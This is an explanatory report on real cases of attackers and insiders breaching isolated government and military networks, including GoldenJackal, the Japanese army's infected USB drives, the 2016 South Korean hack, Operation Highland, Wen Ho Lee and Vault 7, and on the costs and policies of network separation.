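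In 2026 GetUSB.info's *The Return of the USB Worm* reported that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, had uncovered a spying campaign against a government organisation in Southeast Asia. The campaign also used malware that spreads by USB drive, but this alone does not show that the hackers were targeting isolated computers, since such malware also spreads between connected ones.

### GoldenJackal's two toolsets

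ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) is the best public description of a recent attack on isolated government computers. GoldenJackal is a hacking group active since at least 2019. According to SecurityWeek, earlier reports had mentioned a limited number of attacks in Afghanistan, Azerbaijan, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan and Turkey. ESET reported two more victims, a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus and a government organisation in the European Union. The group's tools overlap slightly with those of Turla, a group linked to Russia, but this is weak evidence of who runs GoldenJackal.

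The embassy attack began in August 2019 and used three main programs:

- GoldenDealer moved programs and information across the gap on USB drives.
- GoldenHowl was a back door with several modules for different tasks.
- GoldenRobo collected files and sent them out.

GoldenDealer needed a USB drive to make several trips between a connected computer and an isolated one. Suppose an embassy clerk carries a drive to the isolated computer every Monday and brings it back every Friday. On the first Monday, she clicks on what looks like a folder on the drive, which installs GoldenDealer on the isolated computer. GoldenDealer then saves a description of that computer onto the drive. On Friday, she plugs the drive into her connected computer, where another copy of GoldenDealer sends the description to the hackers' server and downloads the programs they have chosen in reply. On the second Monday, the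 isolated computer runs those programs without her clicking on anything, because GoldenDealer is already running there. Any documents the programs collect can leave on the second Friday at the earliest.

This is slow, but it lets the hackers look at a computer before deciding what to put on it. Lyons reported in The Register that ESET's researchers had never seen this toolset in another attack. They were unsure how GoldenDealer had got onto the embassy's computers.

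From 2022 to 2024 the group used a different toolset, with more specialised programs, against the European organisation. The group also gave infected computers different jobs. According to ESET, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Advanced Threat Group GoldenJackal Exploits Air-Gapped Systems*, some collected files, others acted as local servers that stored and passed on files and settings, and others sent the stolen files out. One program sent them as email attachments and another uploaded them to Google Drive, both of which can look like normal office traffic.

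Dividing the work this way means that only a few computers produce outgoing traffic that might look odd, and defenders who clean one of them may leave the rest of the operation in place. An investigator who finds a single infected computer also sees only a small part of it.

ESET described the material that the hackers collected only as "interesting, likely confidential information". Two separate toolsets in about five years suggest that someone with funding thought the isolated computers were worth the effort, but the public evidence does not show how much the hackers obtained.

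### The Japanese army's USB drives

In a case in Japan, much is known about the drives, but there is no sign of a theft. After an earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula in January 2024, the Middle Army headquarters of the Japan Ground Self-Defense Force, in Itami near Osaka, brought in extra USB drives for the relief work. Its staff used them from April 2024 on various systems, including some separated from the internet. In February 2025, staff found malware on the drives.

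The public heard about it only in June 2026, when the newspaper Nikkei published an investigation based on leaked internal documents. CyberInsider summarised Nikkei's findings in English. The army published its own findings on 15 September, and 三村 (2026) set them out in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明*.

| | Nikkei, from leaked documents | Army and defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Where the drives came from | Ishikawa Prefecture, in March 2024; original source unknown | Headquarters personnel brought them in outside official procurement; original source unknown |
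| Why nobody noticed | Security software left the drives out of its scans, for unknown reasons | Staff skipped the virus check required at every use |
| Contact with computers | More than 50 of about 480 examined had been connected to an infected drive, nearly half of them on isolated networks | No spread found to the systems the drives were used on |
| The malware | A strain that a US security company had linked to a Chinese hacking group | A "classic" type that only copies itself, with no theft or outside contact; no country named |

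The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Someone at headquarters could have brought the drives back from the relief work in Ishikawa, and *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026) also describes them as arriving during that work. Staff could have skipped the manual check while the automatic one was ignoring the drives. The figure of more than 50 computers counts those that had been connected to an infected drive, not all of which were necessarily infected.

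Nikkei reported that the malware runs automatically when someone plugs in the drive, which makes the claim that nothing spread harder to believe. Up-to-date Windows settings might have blocked it on most machines, but it may well have run at least once, because the discovery began when someone noticed an unusually slow computer. The ministry has not published the malware's name, so outside experts cannot check what it could do.

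Nikkei's attribution of the malware to China also calls for caution, because a strain once used by a Chinese group could have reached these drives without the group targeting the Japanese army. USB worms can keep copying themselves for years after their makers stop using them, and they spread to drives their makers never targeted. Still, malware used by spies normally does more than copy itself, so either this strain was unusually simple or one of the two descriptions is incomplete.

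There is good reason to suspect an accident. According to the leaked documents, the drives were counterfeits made in China. They were labelled as 1 terabyte but held only about 240 gigabytes, on cheap memory cards inside the casing. Anyone could buy similar products online, and an attacker would have had trouble predicting that a particular batch would end up in an army headquarters.

Six of the eight drives that headquarters received had the same malware, which is far too many for chance. After the news broke, the prefecture of Mie checked more than 10,000 USB drives used in its offices and found malware on 47, or fewer than one in 200, all of it old and inactive (林, 2026, *三重県、庁内のUSBメモリ47個からマルウェア検知*). The army's drives therefore probably picked up the malware from one source, perhaps a factory, a seller or a single infected computer used with all of them. Someone might also have planted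 it. Investigators could not determine how the drives were infected without knowing where they were bought. The army found that the personnel involved had not known about the infection, according to the Saitama Shimbun's *感染ＵＳＢ、陸自隊員が持ち込み* (2026).

The army already forbade staff to use their own USB drives at work, but headquarters had entered these drives in its equipment register, so they would have looked like any other official drive. Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi said in June that the army had not carried out the required checks and that the systems had suffered no real effect, according to *日自衛隊隨身碟藏中國病毒* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency. If he is right that there was no real effect, the precautions had little to do with it, because they had failed for about ten months. Malware written to steal data quietly might not have slowed anyone's computer.

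### Why getting in is easier than getting data out

If the ministry's account is correct, malware reached isolated military computers without anyone directing it there, and no data came back. One careless person with one USB drive can carry malware across an air gap, but data gets out only if an infected drive returns to a connected computer that is still infected and can still reach the hackers.

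If each crossing of the gap, in either direction, had a 1 in 2 chance of working, malware would get in half the time. A simple theft, which needs one crossing in and one back, would work a quarter of the time. GoldenDealer's method, which needs four crossings to get the first document out, would work one time in 16. The 1 in 2 figure is invented, and real crossings are not independent. In an office where people swap drives all day, every crossing is likely to work, and hackers who fail can wait for the next drive. But each extra crossing gives the defenders another chance to wipe a drive or notice something strange.

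Investigators also have trouble determining how stolen files leave isolated computers. When ESET studied Ramsay, one of the 17 toolsets, it found a component that gathered documents and another that spread the malware by infecting programs on removable drives. According to Schneier's *Ramsay Malware*, ESET could not determine how the operators retrieved the documents. The operators may have used a program that ESET never found, or an accomplice may have collected the files. Ramsay may also have brought back very little.

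An air gap therefore protects secrets better than it protects the computers. The army's drives could just as easily have carried malware that wipes disks.

### Leaks by light, sound and radio

Researchers have found many ways for malware to send data out of an isolated computer without a drive. Mordechai Guri, of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, has developed a large share of them. His team has made a computer signal a camera by blinking its disk-activity light, signal a nearby phone by varying its fan speed, and use its memory chips as a weak radio transmitter. In *Mind The Gap*, Guri (2024) considers what such methods could mean for isolated stores of personal data such as medical records and biometrics.

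The demonstrations convincingly show that these methods are physically possible, but they are slow. Some of the radio techniques reach about 1,000 bits per second. At that speed, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second, and a 5-megabyte document takes around 11 hours. The 614 gigabytes stolen from the Navy's contractor in the Sea Dragon case would take more than 150 years. A spy might reasonably use such a channel to send a password, or a key that unlocks data stolen some other way, but not to copy an entire file server.

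The spy also needs a receiver close by. If drives regularly leave the room, they can carry far more data with much less equipment.

As of December 2021, ESET had found no publicly documented attack that used one of these channels. It mentioned alleged cases, but none that other experts had been able to review. GoldenJackal and TetrisPhantom, which researchers described later, also relied on USB drives. Intelligence services did pick up stray signals from foreign cipher machines during the Cold War, but the machines emitted those signals in normal operation, without malware.

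Attackers may be using methods such as radio signals to cross air gaps, despite the lack of known cases. A radio signal leaves no hidden files on a drive for investigators to find, and an intelligence service using one against a foreign ministry would keep it secret. Still, ESET's advice to deal with the known USB methods before the theoretical ones makes sense for most organisations, because the known methods keep working.

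### Controls on removable media

In November 2008 the US Army banned USB sticks, memory cards and CDs after a worm called agent.btz spread through military networks on removable media (Prince, 2008, *Symantec Sees Rise in USB-Based Malware*). An Army lieutenant quoted in iTnews' *US military bans USB thumb drives* said the ban covered all USB storage, including hard drives, cameras and some printers.

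A total ban is simple to explain but hard to maintain, because people still need to move files. Staff guidance from Japan's Ministry of Defense gives examples of people getting around the rules. One person used a private recordable DVD to bring data from a training area to an office system. Another plugged a private phone into an official computer to charge it and edit saved emails. *三重県庁、私物USBメモリ全廃* (岡田, 2026) reports that employees personally owned 3,789 of the 12,357 drives that Mie prefecture eventually counted, and that the prefecture has now eliminated private drives. Japan's central government planned a nationwide survey of USB use in local governments, according to *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident* (Nakanishi, 2026). *その｢USBメモリ｣は誰がどこで入手した？* (倉持, 2026) describes a deep-rooted dependence on USB drives that has persisted despite the move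 to cloud services.

Most organisations that allow USB drives issue their own and set their computers to reject all others. This would have stopped the army's counterfeit drives if nobody had been able to add them to the approved list, but not TetrisPhantom, which used drives the victims trusted.

Scanning each drive before use works well against old worms like those in Mie. It is much less reliable against a toolset a government built for a few targets, because scanners mostly detect malware that someone has already found. But ESET noted that up-to-date security products can generally detect and block several types of exploit, even when the malware is new. Turning off autorun and installing fixes for shortcut flaws would also interfere with the methods most of the 17 toolsets used. Both measures are cheap, although someone still has to bring the fixes across the air gap.

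Those measures do little to stop data from leaving once malware is inside. An organisation can limit this by using each drive or disc to carry files in only one direction. Staff might bring files in on write-once discs and then shred the discs, so that nothing plugged into the isolated side returns to a connected computer. A data diode enforces the same one-way flow in hardware. Files that have to leave would go through a separate process, on new media, with a person checking the contents. Malware might still hide stolen text in a document approved for removal, but it could no longer use every drive plugged into the isolated side to carry data out.

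Burning and destroying a disc for each transfer is slow and tedious, and staff in an office that moves files twenty times a day will soon look for shortcuts. A data diode or cross-domain solution costs more to set up, but it removes much of the reason for carrying drives.

The Japanese army chose a lighter remedy. It will record where each drive came from and make sure that staff check it for malware every time they use it. The new records should make it harder for a drive of unknown origin to become official equipment. But the check was already compulsory at every use, without exception, when the headquarters skipped it. Setting the isolated computers to block any drive that a separate scanning station had not just cleared would be more reliable, because an officer could not skip the check even in the middle of a disaster response.

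## Isolated networks reached through an overlooked or permitted connection

An attacker doesn't need anyone to carry a USB drive if the isolated network has a working connection to the outside. The owners may have forgotten the connection, or they may have set it up on purpose, for instance to deliver software updates. In 2016 hackers got into the South Korean military's intranet through such a link and, by one lawmaker's account, took 235 gigabytes of data.

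### The link in the South Korean data centre

South Korea's military had three kinds of network: one connected to the internet, an internal one called the intranet, and one for operations. It had long tried to keep military work off the internet-connected network. The Korea Times (2008) quoted a spokesman as saying that staff could not store military data on computers with web access, or even use a word processor on them.

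The information systems of the army, navy and air force came together at the Defense Integrated Data Center. Military prosecutors later worked out how the hackers had got from the internet to the intranet there. Choi, in *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies*, summarises their conclusions, which in outline were:

1. The hackers broke into the company that supplied the military's antivirus software. They studied the software's source code and the company's digital certificates, which computers use to check that a file really comes from the supplier.
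2. They broke into an antivirus relay server on the defence ministry's internet side. Such a server collects updates from the supplier and passes them on to the ministry's computers.
3. They sent malware to servers and PCs on the intranet through a point in the data centre where the intranet and the internet were joined.

Antivirus software is useful for a hacker to control because it runs on nearly every computer, can open every file, and installs what its update server sends. The stolen certificates would presumably have helped the malware pass as a genuine update. The SolarWinds hackers could not have sent commands to a copy of their code on a fully isolated network, but the South Korean link must have carried traffic in both directions, because documents came out.

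Accounts of the link differ. Rhee Cheol-hee, a member of parliament's defence committee, blamed "a simple mistake" and said a connector joining the two networks had been left in place after maintenance, according to South China Morning Post's *Hackers stole US battle plans* (2017). Business Insider, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that one computer was connected to both. Choe and Lee's *Analysis of vulnerabilities and Breaches in a network separation environment* attributes the hack to a weakness in a product for passing data between separated networks.

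These could be partial descriptions of the same equipment, but they point to different remedies. An inspector who found a stray cable would have unplugged it, but would probably have passed an approved linking product despite its flaw.

In October 2017 the government sued the network contractor and the antivirus company for 5 billion won (about $4 million). It claimed that they had connected two servers that should have been separate, and had not reported the hack even after the police told them about it. A Seoul court ruled against the government in August 2020.

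### What the hackers took

The attack began on 4 August 2016, and the military discovered it in September. That autumn Kim Jin-pyo, another member of the defence committee, said the hackers had targeted an antivirus server at the military's cyber command. According to Security Affairs' *South Korea's military cyber command was hacked last month*, he assumed they had taken nothing sensitive from the intranet because it was not directly connected to that server.

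In December the ministry said malware had infected 3,200 computers, 700 of which IBTimes UK described as linked to the intranet. One of the 3,200 belonged to the defence minister. A ministry spokesman quoted by Business Standard confirmed that some confidential information had leaked and said North Korea was presumably responsible. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that this was the first such breach of the intranet.

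Kim's assumption was natural, but people who are sure a network is isolated have little reason to search it for intruders. In *A Study on the hacking countermeasures in Military security*, Kim and Park (2017), one of whom worked at army headquarters, urged the military to give up its "blind faith" in the internal network and to tighten control of the points where it connected to the internet.

Rhee gave the first detailed account of the losses in October 2017. He said the hackers had taken 235 gigabytes, of which the authorities had identified only 53 gigabytes, or 10,700 documents (Gizmodo Australia, 2017). The identified files included two war plans. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea stole classified data*, Operational Plan 5015 was the newest joint plan with the United States for all-out war and reportedly covered killing the North's leaders, while Plan 3100 dealt with smaller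 attacks by the North.

A year after the discovery, nobody had identified the other 182 gigabytes, or 77 percent of the stolen data. If the files in it were the same average size as the identified ones, the hackers took roughly another 37,000 documents. The real number could be far lower, since a few videos or copies of software would fill the same space. A military can rewrite a plan it knows it has lost, but when it can't identify what was taken, it has to either treat everything the hackers could reach as lost or accept that some of its current plans may be in enemy hands.

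The ministry never confirmed Rhee's list. It acknowledged only that "some classified information" was gone and said that more detail would help its enemies, according to *North Korean Hackers Stole U.S.-South Korean War Plans, Lawmaker Says* (Choe, 2017). Rhee's party was in opposition at the time of the breach, so he had some reason to stress how bad it was. But according to Courthouse News, his figures came from documents the ministry gave him after an information request.

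It is also unclear how secret the stolen papers were. Rhee counted nearly 300 confidential documents of lower classification among them, and officials told him that the stolen material was not of top importance. This is hard to reconcile with the loss of the newest war plan. The hackers may have got summaries or extracts instead of the full text. Another explanation, from the South China Morning Post, is that staff had probably not classified the plans properly. If so, the plans may have been on the intranet instead of the operations network, where they belonged, and even a perfect air gap around the operations network would not have protected them.

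The prosecutors blamed North Korea partly because some of the internet addresses used in the attack were around Shenyang, in north-eastern China, and North Korean hackers had used them before. The malware also resembled earlier North Korean programs. A careful impostor could fake both. North Korea denied involvement, but it had the clearest motive for stealing these plans.

### Operation Highland

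The South Korean military noticed its intruders within about two months, but a group that the security company Sygnia described in June 2026 had stayed in its victim's network for nearly ten years. Sygnia called its investigation Operation Highland. *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Sygnia links the group, which it calls Velvet Ant, to China. The victim was a large organisation, which *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026) describes as an unnamed provider of critical infrastructure. The part of its network that the hackers wanted had no direct connection to the internet.

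The hackers started on servers reachable from the internet, where they installed tools disguised as ordinary system processes. They changed a web server to pass certain requests to a second server further inside. A program on the second server then logged in to machines in the isolated part of the network and ran the hackers' scripts. To someone watching the network, this might have looked like a web request followed by an administrator logging in.

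Once inside, the hackers replaced the software that checks passwords on Linux computers. Some altered copies let them in with a secret password, and others recorded users' real passwords. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that resetting everyone's password does not help here, because the altered software records the new ones.

The 2016 date comes partly from files investigators found, in which an older version of the hackers' software had saved users' passwords and commands. The files are good evidence that the group was in the internal network by then, but the route through the web server may be more recent. Sygnia sells help with breaches, so it has a commercial reason to present the case as remarkable, and outsiders cannot check its account because they can't identify the victim.

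Isolation also complicated the clean-up, because most of the affected machines had no internet access and could not download clean software. They ran several versions of Linux, each of which needed its own replacement files, and a wrong file could have locked the administrators out of a working system. Sygnia built a laboratory to rehearse the repair.

### Whether these networks were ever air-gapped

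By CISA's strict definition, the Highland network was segmented rather than air-gapped, because a program on an ordinary server could log in to it without anyone physically carrying data across. Muncaster nevertheless calls it air-gapped, and iThome's *中國駭客組織Velvet Ant滲透關鍵基礎設施，潛伏隔離網路環境近十年* (2026) describes it as completely isolated from the internet. The Dutch research network was also segmented, and there the segmentation apparently held. The South Korean intranet was supposed to be separate from the internet, but it was not air-gapped either while the link was in place.

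If the term "air gap" covers only networks with no path in, neither case counts against air gaps, because by definition nobody can hack an air-gapped network from the internet. That definition is not much help to an organisation whose staff believe its network is isolated, because the organisation needs to know how often such beliefs are right. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps told Muncaster that the relevant question is whether an attacker could eventually reach the system by any path, and that a direct internet connection is only one such path.

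Paths between networks are especially easy to miss when the networks share equipment. CybersecAsia's *Espionage group exploits virtualization infrastructure, evades conventional network defenses* (2025) describes another China-linked group that reached systems believed to be isolated. It mainly targeted hypervisors, which let one physical machine run several virtual ones. If an office server and a server on the protected network run on the same physical machine, someone who controls the hypervisor may be able to reach both, even if a firewall separates them.

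A network diagram shows what the engineers meant to build, so it may not show a forgotten cable. To find one, someone has to inspect the cabling or send test traffic from one network and see whether it reaches the other. They would need to repeat this after every maintenance visit, since Rhee's account suggests that one visit was enough to connect the South Korean networks.

In another serious case, the hackers' route into the network is not public. In August 2023 the Washington Post reported that Chinese military hackers had got into Japan's classified defence networks, and that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had discovered the breach in autumn 2020. *China Hacked Japan’s Military Networks* (Schneier, 2023) quotes former American officials who said that the hackers had "deep, persistent access" and seemed to want anything they could get, including plans and assessments of military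 weaknesses. According to Radio Free Asia's *Tokyo downplays US report of Chinese military hack on Japan*, the head of the NSA and a White House deputy national security adviser flew to Tokyo to brief the defence minister and then the prime minister. The Independent's *Japan refuses to confirm if China hacked its defence networks* quotes Yasukazu Hamada, the defence minister in 2023, as saying that the ministry had not confirmed any leak of classified information through a cyberattack. That could be true even if hackers had been inside the networks. The case is strong evidence that a classified network can be breached, but outsiders cannot tell whether the hackers used a forgotten link, a USB drive or an insider, or how well the network was isolated.

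### What separation costs

Separation burdens an organisation every day, whether or not anyone attacks it. In a May 2017 blog post, Microsoft argued against using it widely. It accepted that separation makes sense for classified military networks and nuclear power plants, where a breach would be bad enough to justify the drawbacks, but it objected to governments that wanted to extend it to ordinary work.

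The first cost is duplicate equipment. A separate network needs its own servers, switches and management tools, with enough capacity for the busiest day. Suppose an agency needs 40 servers for the two days a month when it runs the payroll, and 10 for the other 28. On an isolated network it has to own all 40 and uses an average of 30 percent of them. On a connected network it could own 10 and rent the other 30 from a cloud company for two days. Maintenance also costs more on an isolated network, because technicians can't do it remotely from one central office.

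Updates that staff carry into an isolated network by hand tend to arrive late, and antivirus software needs them so often that hand delivery to a large military network would be very hard to keep up. A server can deliver them automatically, but an attacker may be able to use that connection, as the hackers did with South Korea's antivirus relay. A data diode would deliver the updates without giving the hackers a way to get documents out.

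Separation also slows people down, and some of them get around it. Microsoft warned that employees who find the rules cumbersome may turn to private email, which is often insecure. ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, describes a similar problem in industrial plants. If staff need remote access to a control system and their employer refuses because the system is supposed to be air-gapped, they may set up their own access through mobile wi-fi. The employer then has a connection it does not know about and cannot monitor, which is probably worse than one it had approved.

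Microsoft had a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells both the cloud services that a separated network cannot easily use and the product it proposed as an alternative to idle servers. Oracle (2024), a competitor arguing for isolated cloud regions, says that cloud companies favour shared public clouds because they make more money from them than from isolated ones. In 2023, hackers used a stolen signing key to read the State Department's email in Microsoft's cloud. None of this makes the 2017 arguments wrong. The points about cost and delay are hard to dispute, and the warning about workarounds fits what officials have done with unclassified email and private USB drives. Microsoft's claim that separation makes some aspects of security worse is harder to assess, because the company gave no figures comparing separated networks with connected ones.

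Defenders of separation can argue that an imperfect gap still makes attacks harder. ITPro's *What is an air gap and why do security teams use them?* reports that security teams still value air gaps even though experts warn that they can be breached. In South Korea, the hackers had to break into an antivirus company before they could use its software to attack the military. Velvet Ant had to build a chain of compromised servers and nine versions of one altered login component. Less capable or less patient hackers would probably have chosen other targets.

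This reply is correct but incomplete, because the extra effort matters less to a state that badly wants one particular network. Extra steps should also give defenders more chances to notice an attack, but in Operation Highland nobody noticed for almost a decade. Atkinson advises watching isolated networks much more closely than others, instead of relaxing because they are isolated. Separation plus close monitoring seems clearly better than either alone, though it is also the most expensive option.

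Such attacks may also be getting easier. Rob Hughes, RSA's security chief, told Muncaster that AI can reduce the time and skill people need to run a campaign like Operation Highland. Another security executive worried less about Velvet Ant than about ransomware gangs that copy its methods. If they are right, more groups will be able to cross gaps that only a few governments can cross now. That would be a reason to look harder for hidden links, not to connect more systems.

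### South Korea's graded rules

South Korea long applied network separation far beyond its armed forces. Public agencies had kept their work networks separate from the internet for 19 years under a National Intelligence Service policy, according to Son, a reporter for the technology outlet Digital Today. Choe and Lee write that a legal change in August 2012 extended the requirement to online companies that held the personal data of at least a million users or earned at least 10 billion won from their services. Financial firms came under a similar rule after a cyberattack disrupted three major banks in 2013, according to a paper for the cloud industry by Access Partnership (2024).

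These rules became awkward as more software moved to the cloud. An official on a separated network could not use an AI model or a document service that ran on a company's computers, even to draft a public notice. In May 2026 the government introduced the National Network Security Framework (N2SF) as part of new cybersecurity guidelines. According to Edaily, the government reasoned that uniform separation could no longer provide both security and digital innovation.

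Agencies that adopt N2SF sort their information and systems into three grades. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) and Digital Today describe what each one allows:

- Classified: high-security national data, which must stay physically isolated, with restrictions on outside internet access.
- Sensitive: ordinary internal administrative data, which agencies may connect to private companies' clouds if they have verified security controls.
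- Open: less important information, which agencies may put on the internet.

Under the new guidelines, agencies are also to spend at least 15 percent of their computing budgets on security and make at least 10 percent of their computing staff security specialists, according to Digital Today. Remote workers and system administrators must use more than a password to log in.

Adoption of N2SF is at an early stage. It is not mandatory, and Son reports that the government is speeding up incentives for agencies that have held back. SBS Star's *Public Sector Network Security Paradigm Shifts* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Korea Internet & Security Agency chose six groups of public bodies and security companies for that year's adoption project. Another pilot covers a shared AI platform for the whole government. A related security check for cloud services is due to become fully mandatory in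 the second half of 2027. News reports so far cover pilots, incentives and product launches, and no agency appears to have published figures on whether the new rules have saved money or changed the number of breaches.

There is a good case for the change. It keeps strict isolation for the data that most needs it, and it replaces some of the links that staff would otherwise improvise with approved ones that security teams can monitor. The smaller isolated network is also easier to fund and give attention to, and someone might check every cable.

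But the graded system relies heavily on officials grading information correctly. A Digital Today article about an executive at a security software company reported expectations that open data could exceed 80 percent of the total at agencies that serve the public. Officials grading that much material will make mistakes, and they may not notice when many open records together reveal something sensitive. Under N2SF, a war plan should be in the classified grade, on an isolated network. If South Korean staff did misclassify the plans that hackers took in 2016, the same mistake today could put a plan in the sensitive grade, on a system with an approved connection to a company's cloud.

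## Insiders on isolated research networks: Los Alamos and the CIA

An insider already has a badge and a login from his employer, so he can get into an isolated network without a forgotten cable or malware that travels on USB drives. In the 1990s Wen Ho Lee copied nuclear weapons codes onto tapes at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, though nobody has proved that he gave them to anyone. In 2016 Joshua Schulte took hacking tools from a closed CIA network and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing material about them in 2017.

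### Two sides of one network

Lee worked in X Division, which designed thermonuclear weapons. His work was on programs that simulate how a weapon explodes. The most detailed description of the network he used comes from the prosecution's side, in *Statement for the Record* (Reno and Freeh, 2000), where the attorney general and the FBI director defended their handling of his case to the Senate.

The network had a secure partition for staff with a nuclear weapons clearance and an open partition for unclassified work, which people could reach over the internet. Both partitions used the same file store. Under its rules, which resembled the Bell-LaPadula model, staff could handle unclassified files in the secure partition but not classified files in the open one.

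The secure side had more computing power, so scientists often ran unclassified work there and then needed to move it back to the open side. They did this through a computer called Machine C, which let a file through if the user had typed a label marking it as unclassified.

According to Reno and Freeh, Lee copied files in 1993 and 1994 like this:

1. He gathered classified files on the secure side and bundled them into large archives.
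2. He saved each archive with the command "CL=U", which told the system that the contents were unclassified.
3. He moved the archive through Machine C and saved it in a directory on the open side.
4. He went to a colleague's computer in another division, which had a tape drive but no access to the secure side, and copied the archives onto tapes.

He moved 19 archives this way and put 17 of them on nine tapes. The copying took nearly 40 hours, spread over 70 days.

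The partition prevented anyone from sending these archives to the open side by accident, and Lee himself spent hours on failed attempts. It also prevented colleagues without access to the secure side from reading the files there. But Machine C treated a weapons code the same as a harmless program with the same label. In Bell and LaPadula's model, only trusted programs could move information downwards, but in practice every cleared user of Machine C at Los Alamos could do so.

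At first, X Division scientists had no tape drives of their own and needed a computer specialist's help to make tapes. By 1997 the laboratory allowed staff to attach tape drives directly to secure computers, and that year Lee made a tenth tape without using the open side. Little stopped him from taking tapes out of the building. The Los Angeles Times article *FBI Sends Experts on Chinese Spying to Los Alamos Lab* reported that the laboratory did not normally search its staff.

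The archives on the open side stayed there until early 1999. Until then, anyone with Lee's user number and password could have opened them from anywhere in the world. Lee logged in from Taiwan in 1998 and copied two unclassified files from one archive, according to the Justice Department's internal review, *Final Report* (2000). The FBI could not tell from the logs whether anyone had copied classified files remotely. Some officials reportedly said that no unauthorised person appeared to have opened the codes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

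### Why it took years to notice

Los Alamos had software that profiled each scientist's usual computer use and flagged departures from it. The software flagged Lee's transfers in 1993, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). An Energy Department official who knew of the activity did not look into it or tell the department's counterintelligence staff.

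The software flagged about 180 users in an average week. If each check took half an hour, checking them all would have taken 90 hours a week, which is more than two full-time employees' work. Many other scientists were also moving data at the time because the laboratory was changing its computer systems. A single alert about Lee was therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing.

In 1994, the FBI opened an inquiry into Lee after a senior Chinese nuclear scientist visiting the laboratory turned out to know him well. The FBI also had information that Lee had helped Chinese scientists with computer codes. Lee was still moving files when the inquiry began, but the FBI did not look at the computer staff's records of the transfers, and the staff did not know that the FBI suspected him.

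Agents later decided they needed a court order to search Lee's computer, partly because someone had wrongly told them the laboratory's computers carried no warnings about monitoring. In fact, Lee had signed a form in April 1995 that allowed monitoring. The Justice Department reviewers wrote that this information was "literally just one question away", but the FBI had avoided asking too many questions at the laboratory in case somebody alerted him. The logs also listed file names that weapons scientists would have recognised as classified.

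Managers removed Lee's access to X Division in December 1998. In January he asked the computer help desk to restore his account, and the staff did so, not knowing why it had stopped working. He then deleted more than 360 files over three weeks, and the help desk explained how to erase the automatic backups. Investigators found out what he had been doing only in March 1999, when they searched his office and found a printed list of the files.

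### From 59 counts to one

In 1996 the FBI began investigating whether Lee had given China details of the W-88, an American nuclear warhead. By September 1999 the government was quietly treating the loss of those details as separate from his copying. It never charged him with passing secrets to anyone, and Reno and Freeh acknowledged that the FBI had found no direct evidence that he had done so.

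In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data, some of which carried a possible life sentence. A senior laboratory official testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance". The judge, James Parker, kept him in jail for about nine months, much of it in solitary confinement and sometimes in shackles.

The case weakened badly in the summer of 2000. John Richter, a leading weapons expert, testified that 99 percent of the information was already public. He said the "crown jewels" were the results of nuclear tests, not the simulation codes. The FBI's lead agent admitted he had testified inaccurately about whether Lee had deceived a colleague. The defence also showed that when Lee copied the files, the laboratory had labelled them "Protect As Restricted Data", a handling category for bulky, changing scientific data. The government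 classified them as Secret or Confidential only after he was fired.

Reno and Freeh answered some of this, saying that the tapes did include data from actual tests and that the defence's experts had not examined them. A late change of label also does not make a weapons design less useful to a foreign government, though it matters for judging Lee because the charges depended partly on what he knew and intended. Judge Parker had also ruled that the prosecutors would have to explain the secrets to a jury in open court, an obstacle unrelated to the strength of their evidence.

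On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of keeping a tape outside X Division's secure area, and the government dropped the other 58 counts. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records his sentence as the 278 days he had already served. Lee swore that he had never let an unauthorised person have the tapes or files. Judge Parker apologised for the "unfair manner" in which the government had held him, according to ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*.

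Seven of the tapes remained missing. Lee's lawyers said he had destroyed them, and he disclosed during the plea negotiations that he had copied some of them.

In a 2001 book, Lee said he had made the tapes as backups in case the computers crashed or the laboratory changed its operating system again. He had given the files obvious names and written the procedure in a notebook labelled "How to Download Files", which a spy would be unlikely to do. Other staff said moving files between the two sides had been common practice. But a need for backups does not easily explain why he would have removed classification marks from documents, as prosecutors said he did, or why he copied files that had little to do with his job. His deletions in 1999 look suspicious, though a man who had broken a security rule and knew the FBI was interested in him might have done the same without being a spy.

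The Senate Judiciary Committee found that Lee had put extremely sensitive information at serious risk, and that his harsh treatment raised the question of whether officials had been trying to force a confession. It rejected the claim that investigators had singled him out for his ethnicity. Lee, who was born in Taiwan, believed that they had made him a scapegoat because he was the only Asian American in X Division.

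### The CIA's development network

Schulte was a software engineer at the CIA, whose Center for Cyber Intelligence built hacking tools on a separate network called DevLAN. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the centre's tools, known as Vault 7. Newsday reported that the leak revealed how the CIA broke into Apple and Android phones.

A CIA task force then examined how the agency had lost them. Senator Ron Wyden later released a redacted copy of the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), which is unusually blunt about conditions on DevLAN:

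- Users shared administrator passwords, so a login did not reliably identify a person.
- The network had no effective controls on removable media.
- Most of the sensitive hacking tools were not in compartments, so developers could open tools they were not working on.
- Old data stayed available to users indefinitely.
- Nobody monitored what users did, and the servers kept no adequate audit records.

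*Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (Schneier, 2020) describes trial evidence that Schulte connected outside discs and thumb drives to his workstation and copied a backup file that was several months old. The backup was still worth stealing because it held much of the centre's past work in one place.

DevLAN had nevertheless passed its security certification and met all the CIA's requirements.

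The task force estimated that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It could not narrow the range because DevLAN had so few records. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The task force wrote that if a foreign government had received the files and kept quiet, the CIA "might still be unaware of the loss", and that the same was true of the vast majority of data on similar CIA systems.

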